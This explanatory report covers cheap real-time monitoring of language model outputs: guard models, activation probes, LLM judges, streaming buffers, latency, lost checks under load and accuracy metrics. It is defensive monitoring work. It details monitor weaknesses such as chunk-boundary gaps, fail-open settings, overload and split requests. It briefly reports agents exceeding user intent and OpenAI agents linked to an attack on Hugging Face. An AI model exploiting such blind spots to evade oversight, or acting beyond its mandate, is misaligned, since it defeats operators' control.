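# Cheap real-time monitoring of language model outputs: speed versus accuracy in automated labelling

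## What an output monitor is and what it labels

A large language model is a program that continues text, for example by writing an answer to a question. An output monitor is a second program that reads those answers, or the model's internal state as it writes them, and assigns labels for oversight. A label is a judgement, such as "unsafe" or "contains a phone number", about a word, a passage, a whole response or an entire exchange. Companies use monitors because their models write far more than people could check. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) lists the usual targets: harmful content, misbehaviour in the working notes that some models write before they answer, malicious instructions planted in material a model reads (prompt injection), leaks of personal data, and invented facts.

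Alibaba's Qwen team publishes an example for its monitor, Qwen3Guard, in which a user asks a chatbot how to make a bomb and the chatbot refuses. Given both the question and the refusal, the monitor returns three lines: safety "Safe", categories "None" and refusal "Yes". Given only the question, it returns "Unsafe" and "Violent". The label therefore depends on which text the monitor is judging, since a dangerous question can have a harmless answer. Ordinary code then extracts the verdict from the monitor's reply, and the service can show the answer, withhold it, cut it off partway or hold it for human review.

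Someone still has to decide which labels count as a pass. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a version of the same monitor that labels a response piece by piece. The software gives "Safe" a risk score of 0, "Controversial" (harmful only in some contexts) 0.5 and "Unsafe" 1, and keeps the highest score it finds. The strict setting passes only "Safe" text, while the looser one also passes "Controversial" text. If the monitor returns nothing usable, the text fails.

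### Tokens, hidden states and scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that the model represents as numbers, as Kiely explains in *LLM Inference Mechanics*. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Real systems save intermediate results for the earlier tokens and process only the newest. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, notes that a naive program would reprocess the entire text at every step. Even with saved results, each new token normally needs its own pass through the model.

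All the tokens of a prompt exist at the start, so the hardware can process them in a single parallel step, but the tokens of the answer have to be generated one after another. *AI: It's All About Inference Now* (Gschwind, 2025) traces much of the engineering of these systems to this difference. It also affects monitors, since most of the accurate ones are themselves language models. A monitor can process a finished response of 500 tokens in one parallel step, but it needs about 500 sequential passes to write 500 tokens of commentary.

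To predict the next token, the model computes a long list of numbers for each token at every layer. This list, called the hidden state or activation, carries information about the token and the text before it. Whoever runs the model can copy the list and use it for something else.

Most monitors compute a score first and derive the label from it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest case, a linear probe. (Theirs screens prompts for cyberattack requests, but the calculation is the same for a response.) Take the hidden state x of each token at one middle layer. Multiply its entries by a list of learned weights w and add up the products, which gives one number per token, w·x. Average these over all the tokens, add a learned constant b, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1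 + e^(−z)):

score = σ(average of w·x over the tokens + b)

label = "unsafe" if the score exceeds the threshold, otherwise "safe"

If the sum inside the brackets is 1, the score is about 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 flags that response, and a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. Lowering the threshold can only raise recall, the share of bad outputs that the monitor flags, but it can also raise the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. The service has to choose the threshold based on which mistake would harm it more and how many flagged cases its reviewers can review.

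### The labelling methods, roughly in order of cost

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor by its view (which text it sees), its cadence (at which points it checks) and its scoring function. For monitors that are language models, they then put the cost per conversation as a sum:

cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × samples per check × tokens written

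Each time a monitor rereads a token, that token counts again toward the total it reads. In a conversation of ten equally long messages, a monitor that checks each message once, on its own, reads ten messages' worth of text, while one that rereads the whole conversation so far at each check reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 messages' worth.

This formula doesn't apply to pattern rules, because they use no learned model. A rule scans a text's characters for a match with a list of banned words or a regular expression, which describes the form of a string (such as three digits, a hyphen, then four digits). It returns the match and its position. The code that extracts the verdict from Qwen3Guard's reply is a rule of this kind. Pattern rules need only a little computation per character, on an ordinary processor. But a rule that searches for "bomb" flags an essay about the Blitz and misses bomb-making instructions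 written without the word.

A small text classifier reads words or tokens and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories. The simplest ones weigh word counts, as early spam filters did. Larger ones are neural networks with perhaps a hundred million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger networks and longer texts require more computation. The developer needs labelled examples of every category before training the classifier, and has to retrain it when the policy changes.

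An activation probe reads the internal activations of the model that produced the text, whereas a text monitor infers risk from the visible interaction (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026, *When Do Model Internals Help?*). The linear probe above is one example, and other probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. A probe returns a score for each token or for the whole text. It adds little computation because the monitored model has already computed the hidden states while writing its answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) states that this saving depends on the activations being available without extra computation. A company that runs its own model meets this condition, so a probe may well need less computation than a small text classifier. A customer who buys answers from somebody else's model never sees the hidden states and would have to run another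 model to get any.

A guard model is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and responses against a safety policy. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two designs, each in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The generative version takes the policy and the exchange as input and generates a verdict in words, as in the bomb example. The streaming version instead uses classification heads, small extra layers that turn the hidden state at each token into probabilities for a severity level and a category of harm. A head resembles a probe, but it uses the guard's hidden state rather than the monitored model's, so the guard has to run too. The amount of computation depends mostly on the guard's size and the number of input tokens, because the written verdict is short or absent. A generative guard can also provide a graded score. Pramod and colleagues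 use the probability that the guard assigns to the token "unsafe" instead of the word it would have generated.

Training determines much of what a guard model can label. Qwen3Guard has eight categories for responses, including violence, self-harm, copyright violation and the disclosure of personal data. Pramod and colleagues point out that the guards they used have no category for an AI agent that follows a planted instruction.

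An LLM judge avoids that restriction because it is a general language model with a prompt that describes what to look for, so operators can change the policy by editing the prompt. Kramár and colleagues append the text to a fixed detection prompt, run the model and parse its reply. This gives a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to adjust. Pramod and colleagues instead ask for a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and, where they can, average several samples. This restores an adjustable threshold, but the judge has to generate more text. The main cost comes from the judge's size. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a judge about as capable as the monitored model could double the cost of the whole service.

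The most expensive method is a judge that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. It returns a label and a rationale, which a reviewer can check against each other. In the cost model of Pramod and colleagues, written reasoning multiplies the number of tokens written by a further ten to a hundred. A verdict of 5 tokens becomes 50 to 500, and taking five samples brings the total to between 250 and 2,500. The judge generates the tokens within each sample one at a time, so written reasoning also adds delay. In a cascade, a cheap monitor checks every response and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower monitor, so a service need not use the expensive method every time.

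### Classification and extraction

The methods so far mostly classify text as safe or unsafe, or by kind. *SentGuard* (2026) distinguishes monitors that check the full response, each completed sentence or each token. *FreoStream* (2026) formally defines token-level monitoring. At every step, the monitor takes the user's prompt, the part of the response generated so far (the prefix) and the newest token, and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). A monitor that labels prefixes in this way while the response is still being generated is a streaming monitor.

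Extraction identifies the names, claims or private data in a text and where each one appears. Given the sentence "Call Dr Osei on 020 7946 0958", a classifier returns "personal data: yes", while an extractor returns the name and the telephone number, each with its position. The classifier's answer is enough to block the response, but the service needs the extractor's output to black out the number and release the rest. Extraction can also fail in more ways than classification, because an extractor can miss an item, invent one, or return only part of one, such as a telephone number without its last four digits. Its labels also depend more on one another, since a digit belongs to a telephone number only if its neighbours do.

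In practice, classification and extraction overlap. The Mozilla.ai software joins neighbouring flagged tokens into spans and reports each span's position and category, which turns token classifications into a rough extraction. Pramod and colleagues' extract-and-evaluate monitor works in the opposite order, first quoting passages from the conversation and then scoring only the quotations.

### Why a slower monitor should be more accurate

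It seems obvious that a service which wants fast labels must accept worse ones. Spelled out, the reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. More information or more computation cannot make an ideal labeller worse.
2. Fast monitors use less of both.
3. So a slower monitor is at least as accurate as a fast one.

Premise 1 is close to a theorem. Let X be the text that the fast labeller sees, say the first half of a response, and let the slow labeller see X together with the rest, Z. Every labelling rule that uses X alone is open to the slow labeller as well, since it can disregard Z. The best rule in a larger collection cannot have a higher error rate than the best rule in a smaller collection inside it, so

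lowest error rate with X and Z ≤ lowest error rate with X.

Giving the best possible labeller more text or more time can't increase its errors. Suppose 30 of every 100 responses with a certain opening are harmful. A labeller that sees only the opening does best to label them all "safe", which is wrong 30 times. If it also sees the endings, its errors fall to zero if the endings settle every case and stay at 30 if they carry no information. Extra time can't increase errors either, because a labeller allowed ten seconds can stop after one and return the answer it has.

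The proof covers only labellers that make the best possible use of their input. A real monitor's training or prompt determines how it uses its input, and it may not be able to ignore unhelpful information. A single harmful sentence can be easy to miss in a long response. A written argument can lead a judge to change a correct first verdict to a wrong one, and a monitor that builds on its earlier labels can carry an early mistake forward. The extract-and-evaluate design in effect assumes that premise 1 can fail, since its second step deliberately works from less text. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the premise holds for real monitors, and the answer may differ for different kinds of saving.

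Fast monitors save time in four main ways. They can label each token or response independently of the others. They can process only part of the text, such as a prefix, or a response without its prompt. They can return a score without writing out reasoning first. They can also reuse the monitored model's computation, as probes do, so that no second model has to process the text.

The first three savings fit premise 2 well enough, because each removes something the monitor could otherwise have used. The fourth, using a probe, does not fit. A probe adds very little computation of its own, but it draws on everything the monitored model computed, and that model may be much larger than any guard. It also has access to hidden states, which no text monitor has. Neither a probe nor a text monitor has all the information the other has, so the inequality above does not apply, and we cannot tell from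 the argument which would be more accurate, even if both were ideal labellers.

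## What a monitor must do to work in real time

A monitor works in real time if its verdict arrives before the action that the verdict could prevent, so how fast it has to be depends on the action. In a chat, the action is showing words to the user, and even a check that takes a tenth of a second is too slow if the user has read the words before it finishes. An AI agent also writes tool calls, which are instructions for another program to do something, such as send an email or delete a file, and the monitor has to finish before that program runs. For a report that a company will publish tomorrow, a check that takes thirty seconds is fast enough.

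A synchronous monitor checks text before it is released, or a tool call before it runs. An asynchronous monitor checks during release or afterwards, so it can't stop a harmful response from starting, though a fast monitor can still cut off the rest.

### Holding text back and letting it go

The safest arrangement is to hold the whole response until the monitor has finished checking it, so that harmful text reaches the user only if the monitor fails to recognise it. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a language model, holds responses this way by default, according to NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*. The drawback is that the user sees nothing while the model writes, which takes 6.25 seconds for a 500-token answer at 80 tokens a second.

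Most chat services avoid the empty screen by streaming, which shows the text as the model writes it. A monitor can check streamed text using a buffer, where the service collects a chunk of text, checks it, releases it and starts on the next one. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need a lot of context, such as those for invented facts, and 128 tokens where delay matters more. It warns that smaller chunks can miss a violation that runs from one chunk into the next. To reduce that risk, its toolkit includes 50 tokens of earlier text in each check by default.

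At 80 tokens a second, a 200-token buffer delays the text by 2.5 seconds and a 20-token buffer by 0.25 seconds, plus the time the check takes. The smaller buffer needs ten times as many checks and makes the monitor reread more text. If each check covers 50 earlier tokens as well as the new ones, the monitor reads 250 tokens for every 200 new ones with the large buffer, and 70 for every 20 with the small one.

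The monitor blocks any chunk that fails the check, but the user has already received the earlier chunks. This matters when only later text shows that the earlier text is harmful. For example, a list of chemical steps may look like school laboratory work until the last line names the product, when the user already has the steps.

The toolkit also has a setting that removes the wait. It sends each token to the user at once and keeps a copy for the monitor, which starts work when the copied text reaches the size of a chunk. If the chunk fails, the toolkit puts an error message into the stream. NVIDIA acknowledges that the toolkit may already have sent the objectionable text, and leaves the developer's application to deal with that. The application can clear the screen, but the user may have read the text by then. In the same post, NVIDIA says that chunk-by-chunk checking keeps unsafe partial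 outputs from users. That can be true only with this setting off, but the post's sample configuration has it on.

The table compares these arrangements for a 500-token answer, written at 80 tokens a second, with a monitor that takes 60 milliseconds per check.

| Arrangement | First words appear after | Harmful text that can reach the user, even if the monitor labels every check correctly |
|---|---|---|
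| Hold the whole answer | 6.31 s | None |
| Hold each 200-token chunk | 2.56 s | Earlier chunks that looked harmless on their own |
| Hold each 20-token chunk | 0.31 s | The same, with less context for each check |
| Release at once, check every 200 tokens | 0.01 s | The same, plus up to about 205 tokens of the passage that fails |
| Release at once, check every 20 tokens | 0.01 s | The same, plus up to about 25 tokens of the passage that fails |

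The 205 is a full chunk plus the five or so tokens that the model writes during the check.

Some products either hold back the whole response until it has been checked or block nothing. Cloudflare sells a filter that sits between an application and a language model and uses Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the filter does not support streaming, and its handling of a streamed response depends on the address to which the application sends its request. At one address, the filter collects the full response, checks it and delivers it in one piece. At the other, the user receives the whole stream whatever the filter finds, and the filter only records the result. A developer who switches from the first address to the second loses all blocking of streamed responses, even without changing any safety setting.

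Cisco's DefenseClaw combines the methods. According to documentation from Cisco AI Defense, it holds the first 1,024 bytes of a response (about 250 tokens of English) and checks them before releasing anything. It then scans again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters, or roughly every 125 tokens. These scans use only pattern rules, because the developers found calls to an LLM judge too slow for every chunk. The fuller inspection comes after the response has ended, so a harmful passage that matches no pattern reaches the user in full before a judge can recognise it.

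For tool calls, DefenseClaw is stricter and holds the entire call until it has passed inspection. Unlike text, a tool call can't be used until it is complete, so holding it adds only the time the check takes. Mistakes also do more harm in tool calls than in text, since a service may not be able to recover a deleted file. A developer who can check only one kind of output synchronously should probably choose tool calls.

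### Live video

The video company Runway faced the same choice when it prepared to generate video live. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) explains that Runway's older products checked the user's request, generated the video, checked the result and only then showed it. In a live stream, Runway can't check the finished video before showing it, because the user watches each frame as the model produces it.

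Runway's new system still checks the request first. It then sends frames to a classifier while the user watches, and stops the stream if the classifier finds prohibited content. The classifier has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion per input, which makes it about as fast as a much smaller model. A check takes less than half a second on average. McDowell calls the system synchronous, but in this report's terms the frame check is asynchronous, because the user receives frames before the classifier returns a result.

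In Runway's tests, the check on requests stopped the most serious material, but borderline requests sometimes got past it. Testers then saw glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. The delay averages at most half a second, or 12 frames at 24 frames a second, but some checks may well take longer and let more through.

Runway runs one more check, on the whole video, before anyone can download or share it, because frames that are acceptable individually can form an unacceptable sequence. This final check can take longer than the live one because it is meant to stop the video from spreading, not to limit what a single viewer sees, and only has to finish before the video is released. A text service could likewise run a fast monitor while it streams an answer to the screen, then a slower one before the user can publish the answer or pass it to another program.

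### Checks that come after the event

A monitor that checks one request at a time will miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes a system from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that looks for such patterns across many stored conversations. When it finds one, it opens a case for the customer's security team to investigate. It can also detect AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

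A late check can also use a slower, more careful monitor. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that reason in writing about a policy before they label a text, and recommends them where the quality of the label and its explanation matters more than speed.

A late check cannot prevent the harm it finds. In July 2026, OpenAI traced an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents about a week after the attack. Asynchronous monitoring on that timescale helps with investigating an incident and preventing the next one, so it can supplement a synchronous monitor but can't replace one.

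### Delay and throughput

A monitor may affect either or both of the delays that users notice. The delay before the first token includes everything that happens before any text appears, such as checking the prompt or filling the first buffer. The delay between tokens includes whatever the server does each time the model writes one.

At 80 tokens a second, each token takes 12.5 milliseconds. Suppose the server calls a guard model after each token and waits 60 milliseconds for the verdict before it writes the next. Each token then takes 72.5 milliseconds, so the speed drops to about 14 tokens a second and the 500-token answer takes 36 seconds instead of 6. That is too slow for a chat service, so the server can't wait for a guard call of this length after every token.

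The guard can run alongside the model instead. The model writes 4.8 tokens in 60 milliseconds, so a guard that handles one call at a time can keep up if it checks every fifth token. To check every token, the service would need about five calls in progress at once, which takes more hardware. The extra hardware would let the guard process more text per second, but each verdict would still arrive 60 milliseconds after its token.

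Cloudflare says its filter typically adds about 500 milliseconds to a request, and more for long ones. That delay is tolerable once per response. But the model writes 40 tokens in half a second, so a monitor this slow could keep up with a 20-token buffer only if at least two of its calls ran at the same time.

Throughput, the amount of text a monitor processes per second, has to match the output of the whole service. If 64 users each receive 80 tokens a second, the service produces 5,120. A monitor that can process 5,000 seems almost adequate. But it falls behind by 120 tokens every second, and after an hour at full load it is 432,000 tokens behind, so that a new response has to wait 86 seconds for its turn. Any lasting shortfall, however small, eventually makes a real-time monitor late. (Quiet periods let it catch up, so what counts is how long the busy ones last.)

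A guard that rereads the whole response so far after every 20 tokens processes 20 + 40 + … + 500 = 6,500 tokens by the end of a 500-token answer, thirteen times the answer's length. A monitor that saves its intermediate results processes each token only once.

The average delay is also a poor guide to the slowest calls, and a buffered stream stalls whenever one of its checks is slow. Suppose one call in a hundred takes more than a second. An answer checked in three chunks has about a 3% chance of at least one slow call. With 25 chunks, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Small buffers shorten the usual wait but give each response more opportunities to stall. A developer should therefore ask a vendor for the delay that 99% or 99.9% of calls stay under, as well as the average.

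### Overload, and checks that never happen

Every monitor will at some point fail to respond because it is overloaded, has crashed or can't be reached. A service that then releases the unchecked text fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. If the guard model in Cloudflare's filter doesn't respond, the filter blocks the request if the customer has set any category of harm to "block", but lets it through unchecked if categories are set only to "flag".

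It makes sense to fail closed on tool calls and the most severe categories of harm, and to fail open on the rest. When a service fails closed, a fault in the monitor becomes a fault in the whole service, which few customers would accept for the sake of catching mild profanity. For severe harms, the average failure rate understates the risk of failing open, because someone who can overload the monitor can then send a request that it would have blocked. The service also has to set a time limit after which it treats a missing response from the monitor as a failure, since otherwise a slow monitor would freeze the stream.

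It is more worrying when checks go missing and nobody notices. In a project named Iris, the AI company Reflection AI and the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers, tested safety monitoring under load. *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), podcast notes published by AI in Testing Daily, reports that 18.38% of the safety checks were lost with 64 users at once and the server's standard memory clean-up. With memory handling that protected the monitor's data, the server missed no checks during six hours of sustained traffic, in which it produced 59.95 million tokens, or about 2,800 a second.

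A likely explanation is that a busy server deletes saved results to make room for new requests, and may do so before the monitor has used them. A test with one request at a time would not reveal this. The notes are a second-hand account, and how much the 18% loss matters depends on how many checks each response gets. If each response gets only one, and the losses are random, a monitor with 95% recall in the laboratory has a recall of 0.95 × 0.816, or about 78%, in service. If each response gets dozens, the remaining checks may catch what the lost one would have caught. With one check per response, failing closed (blocking any response whose check is lost) would not be a remedy, because it would block almost a fifth of all traffic.

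An operator has to measure coverage, the share of outputs that the monitor checks, in the running system. The simplest way is to count the checks that should have happened and compare that with the number of verdicts returned.

The verdict must also reach whatever controls the stream. DefenseClaw sits in the path of the text and can end the stream itself by sending a notice that it has blocked the response, followed by the normal end-of-stream signal. If a monitor only returns a score, the application must check the score and act on it. If the developer forgets this step, the stream will continue even when the monitor detects a problem in time.

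### Why a small classifier can slow a large model

Activation probes are an alternative to slow guard calls, but even a tiny probe can slow the server noticeably. *PGuard* (2026), from a safety group at Alibaba, explains why and describes a monitor built to avoid the slowdown.

Language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), while an ordinary processor (CPU) continuously sends them operations. Each operation takes some minimum time to start, however small the calculation, so a classifier made of many small operations can spend more time starting them than calculating. Worse, if the CPU stops to collect a score, it may have to wait for the GPU to finish its current work, and it sends the GPU no new operations while it waits. Servers generate text for many users in one batch, so this pause delays all of them.

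If a monitor keeps a memory of earlier tokens, the server has to store a separate memory for each request and find the right one at every step, even as requests join and leave the batch. Because this memory changes token by token, the monitor also has to process prompts in order, which loses the GPU's advantage of parallel processing.

PGuard is a probe that reads several of the monitored model's layers, and it comes in three versions. The stateless version labels each token from that token's hidden states alone. Another keeps running averages of the hidden states, and a third uses a small recurrent network, which updates a stored list of numbers at each token of the response. (On average, the versions with a memory label responses more accurately.)

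To save computation, PGuard updates its memory at every token but computes a score only once every *p* tokens. The score at token 200 can still reflect all 200 tokens. With *p* = 10, the server skips 90% of the scoring, and the delay before a token is covered by a score is at most nine tokens, or 0.11 seconds at 80 tokens a second. Servers record the sequence of GPU operations for one token and replay the recording for each new token, so a scoring step inside the recording would run every time. PGuard splits the recording in two and replays the scoring part only when a score is due.

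For prompts, it makes use of the mathematics of the running average. Let h₁, h₂, h₃ be the hidden states of three tokens, m₀ the memory before them, and α a fixed number between 0 and 1. The rule for updating the memory is

m_t = α·h_t + (1 − α)·m_(t−1)

This looks as if it must go one token at a time. But if we substitute each step into the next, we get

m₃ = (1 − α)³·m₀ + α(1 − α)²·h₁ + α(1 − α)·h₂ + α·h₃

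With α = 0.5, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. They don't depend on the text, and all the hidden states in a chunk of the prompt are available together, so the GPU can compute the sum in a single matrix multiplication without first computing m₁ and m₂. The recurrent version uses a more complicated rule that can't be expanded into such a sum, so it condenses the whole prompt into a starting memory in one parallel step and goes token by token only through the response.

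PGuard also merges small operations into larger ones, which reduces the matrix multiplications for its nine classifiers, one for each group of risks, from eighteen to two. Finally, it copies the scores from the GPU to ordinary memory while the model keeps running, and the server reads them at a point where it would have paused anyway.

### What the monitoring costs

The Alibaba group measured PGuard's slowdown by alternating runs of the same model with and without it on the same machines. Each run had 256 requests, eight at a time, with prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512. On a model with 122 billion parameters, the stateless version of PGuard reduced the number of tokens the server produced per second by 0.82 to 1.18%, the recurrent version by 1.41 to 1.65%, and the version with running averages by 2.11 to 2.26%. If the same percentages held for a stream of 80 tokens a second,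 the largest reduction would slow it to about 78.

*PGuard* also adds the improvements one at a time to show how each affected the loss. The recurrent version on the 122-billion-parameter model started with a loss of 3.48%. Four changes that merged or parallelised its calculations reduced this only to 3.21%. Non-blocking delivery then cut it to 1.29%, and scoring at selected tokens cut it to 0.92%. Most of the avoidable loss in this version therefore came from waiting. In the stateless version, merging the classifiers helped most, and non-blocking delivery increased the loss slightly, from 1.17% to 1.50%.

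Differences of less than a percentage point in these results are probably noise. The paper reports losses of both 0.92% and 1.65% for what appears to be the same setting, the recurrent version on this model with prompts of 4,096 tokens. In one test on a smaller model, the server ran 0.88% faster with the stateless monitor than without it, even though the monitor adds work. Eight requests at a time is also a light load for a commercial service. In a separate comparison with the server at full capacity, one version of PGuard raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%. Running a second large guard model raised the total to as much as 2.7 times the original, so an error of a percentage point or two would not change the comparison.

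These are the developers' own measurements, as is the other recent figure for a monitor of this type. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026) that SingProbe, from the Chinese company Ant, adds less than 0.5% to the work of generating tokens on one of Ant's models in commercial use. That is lower than most of Alibaba's figures, but it leaves out prompt processing, which was the main source of PGuard's overhead. SingProbe works with SGLang and with vLLM, another common program for serving models, and covers 29 openly available models. Developers who run one of those models themselves can get a score during generation without building a monitor from scratch, but they still have to set whether their application raises an alert, stops the answer or generates a new one.

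## Measuring a monitor's accuracy when harmful outputs are rare

A monitor can return every verdict on time and still be wrong. It may flag a bad output (a hit) or miss it, and it may pass an acceptable output or flag it (a false alarm). The usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these counts:

recall = hits / all bad outputs

false-positive rate (FPR) = false alarms / all acceptable outputs

precision = hits / all flagged outputs

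F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common bad outputs are, because recall is measured only on bad outputs and the false-positive rate only on harmless ones. Precision, the chance that a flagged output is bad, does depend on it, and determines how much of a reviewer's day goes to false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is never more than twice the lower of the two. The share of correct verdicts is almost useless here, because if one output in 10,000 is bad, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time.

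Suppose a service produces 10 million outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and can choose between two monitors.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Hits | 900 | 600 |
| False alarms | about 100,000 | about 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 11% |
| F1 on this traffic | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| F1 on a test set that is half bad | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A false-positive rate of 1% across 9,999,000 acceptable outputs produces about 100,000 false alarms. At a minute per flagged output, reviewers would need about 1,700 hours to check everything that monitor A flags, and 93 hours for monitor B. Monitor A finds 300 more bad outputs than monitor B, but raises more than 300 extra false alarms for each one. That is far too many if people review every flagged output or the service blocks them all, but it may be acceptable if a flag only sends the output to a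 second, more careful monitor.

The last two rows show how F1 can be misleading. Developers often test monitors on sets with similar numbers of bad and acceptable examples, since a random sample of traffic would contain hardly any bad ones. Monitor A has a much higher F1 than monitor B on a set that is half bad, but a much lower one on the real traffic, solely because the share of bad outputs differs. An F1 score therefore means little without that share. A developer who knows a monitor's recall and false-positive rate can calculate its precision for any share.

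AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, has a different weakness. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from its highest setting to its lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the area covers false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and few services could tolerate more than 1%. Rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area, so a monitor could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.99. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids this problem because it measures the monitor's performance at a threshold the service might use.

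### What happens when the harmless examples get harder

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how far apart the two numbers can be. The benchmark tests monitors on prompts, not responses, but the calculation is the same. The harmful prompts come from three public collections. The harmless ones are 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 250 prompts from XSTest that look harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives the range over the three harmful collections. The first three monitors are guard models and the last two are activation probes.

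| Monitor | Recall at 1% FPR, ordinary prompts | Recall at 1% FPR, prompts that look harmful | AUROC, ordinary prompts | AUROC, prompts that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 0.80–0.95 | 0.15–0.31 | 0.988–0.997 | 0.762–0.856 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.94–0.99 | 0.87–0.93 | 0.992–0.998 | 0.983–0.995 |
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Latent Guard | 0.49–0.76 | 0.31–0.61 | 0.950–0.988 | 0.890–0.967 |
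| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.60–0.87 | 0.77–0.94 | 0.961–0.992 | 0.970–0.996 |

ShieldGemma, a 9-billion-parameter guard model from Google, has much lower recall when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Its recall falls by 0.54 to 0.69, while its AUROC falls by only 0.14 to 0.23. Most developers would still notice a problem if AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.82. The AUROC for all the prompts combined is more misleading, because 0.939 looks respectable but the recall is 0.304.

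WildGuard performs almost as well after the change, and Llorente-Saguer's own probe does better on the prompts that look harmful than on the ordinary ones. A set of harmless examples can therefore be hard for one monitor and easy for another. A published recall at 1% FPR should come with a description of the harmless examples, and the most useful examples come from the traffic the monitor will screen.

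The figures are also imprecise. With 250 harmless prompts, a 1% false-positive rate allows two or three false alarms, so the threshold depends on the two or three highest-scoring harmless prompts. Llorente-Saguer gives the uncertainty for one version of the probe, tested on all 750 harmless prompts. The 95% interval for its AUROC is 0.975 to 0.986, but the interval for its recall at a 1% false-positive rate is much wider, from 0.455 to 0.840. Measuring lower false-positive rates takes far more data. If a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless examples, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 1.2% for 250 examples. To show that monitor B's rate is no higher than 0.05%, a developer would need about 6,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

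### False alarms add up over a long response

So far, each output has had one verdict. A streaming monitor produces many scores for each response, and one false alarm is enough to interrupt it. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a response of 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

If a monitor checks every token and has a 0.01% chance of wrongly flagging each one, independently of the others, it will raise a false alarm in 39% of 5,000-token responses. To keep false alarms to 0.05% of 1,000-token responses, it could wrongly flag only about one token in two million. Checking less often helps. At the same 0.01% error rate, 50 checks per response give a false alarm in only 0.5% of responses.

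Real errors are not independent. Hidden states at neighbouring tokens reflect much the same text, so a monitor that wrongly flags one token will probably flag its neighbours too. If false alarms came in runs of 50 tokens, the same rate of one token in 10,000 would affect only about 0.2% of 1,000-token responses, or 0.01% if each run covered a whole response. The error rate per token therefore leaves the rate per response uncertain by a factor of almost a thousand.

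Errors also cluster by subject. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) examined the classifiers that Anthropic used to detect harmful conversations with its Claude models. These classifiers often flagged harmless conversations, such as advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A low average false-alarm rate can therefore hide a high rate for some users. If a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless conversations, and all the flagged ones concern a hobby that makes up 0.5% of the traffic, then one in ten conversations about that hobby gets a false alarm.

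A developer can avoid guessing how the errors are related by setting the threshold on whole harmless conversations. The developer runs the monitor over, say, 20,000 of them as it would run in service, with the same spacing between checks and any smoothing of the scores, and records the highest score in each conversation. To allow false alarms in 0.05% of conversations, the developer sets the threshold so that ten of these 20,000 scores exceed it. The conversations have to match real traffic in length and subject, since longer ones offer more chances for an error. The developer then measures recall by running the monitor over whole harmful conversations with the same settings and threshold.

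### Who decides what the true label is

All the measures so far require knowing which outputs are harmful. Those labels usually come from human annotators, who disagree with each other. Simple agreement overstates their consistency, because two people who each flagged 10% of outputs at random would still agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which is 0 when agreement equals the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

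*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.506 among three people who labelled 100 messages to chatbots as collaborative or directive. An automated classifier's kappa with their majority label was only 0.269. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), two people and an AI classifier labelled the same conversations with a joint kappa of 0.605, and the classifier agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other. The researchers took this as a sign that the cases were ambiguous. Neither study concerns safety, and annotators may agree more about bomb-making instructions. But many safety labels, such as Qwen3Guard's "Controversial", are vaguer than that.

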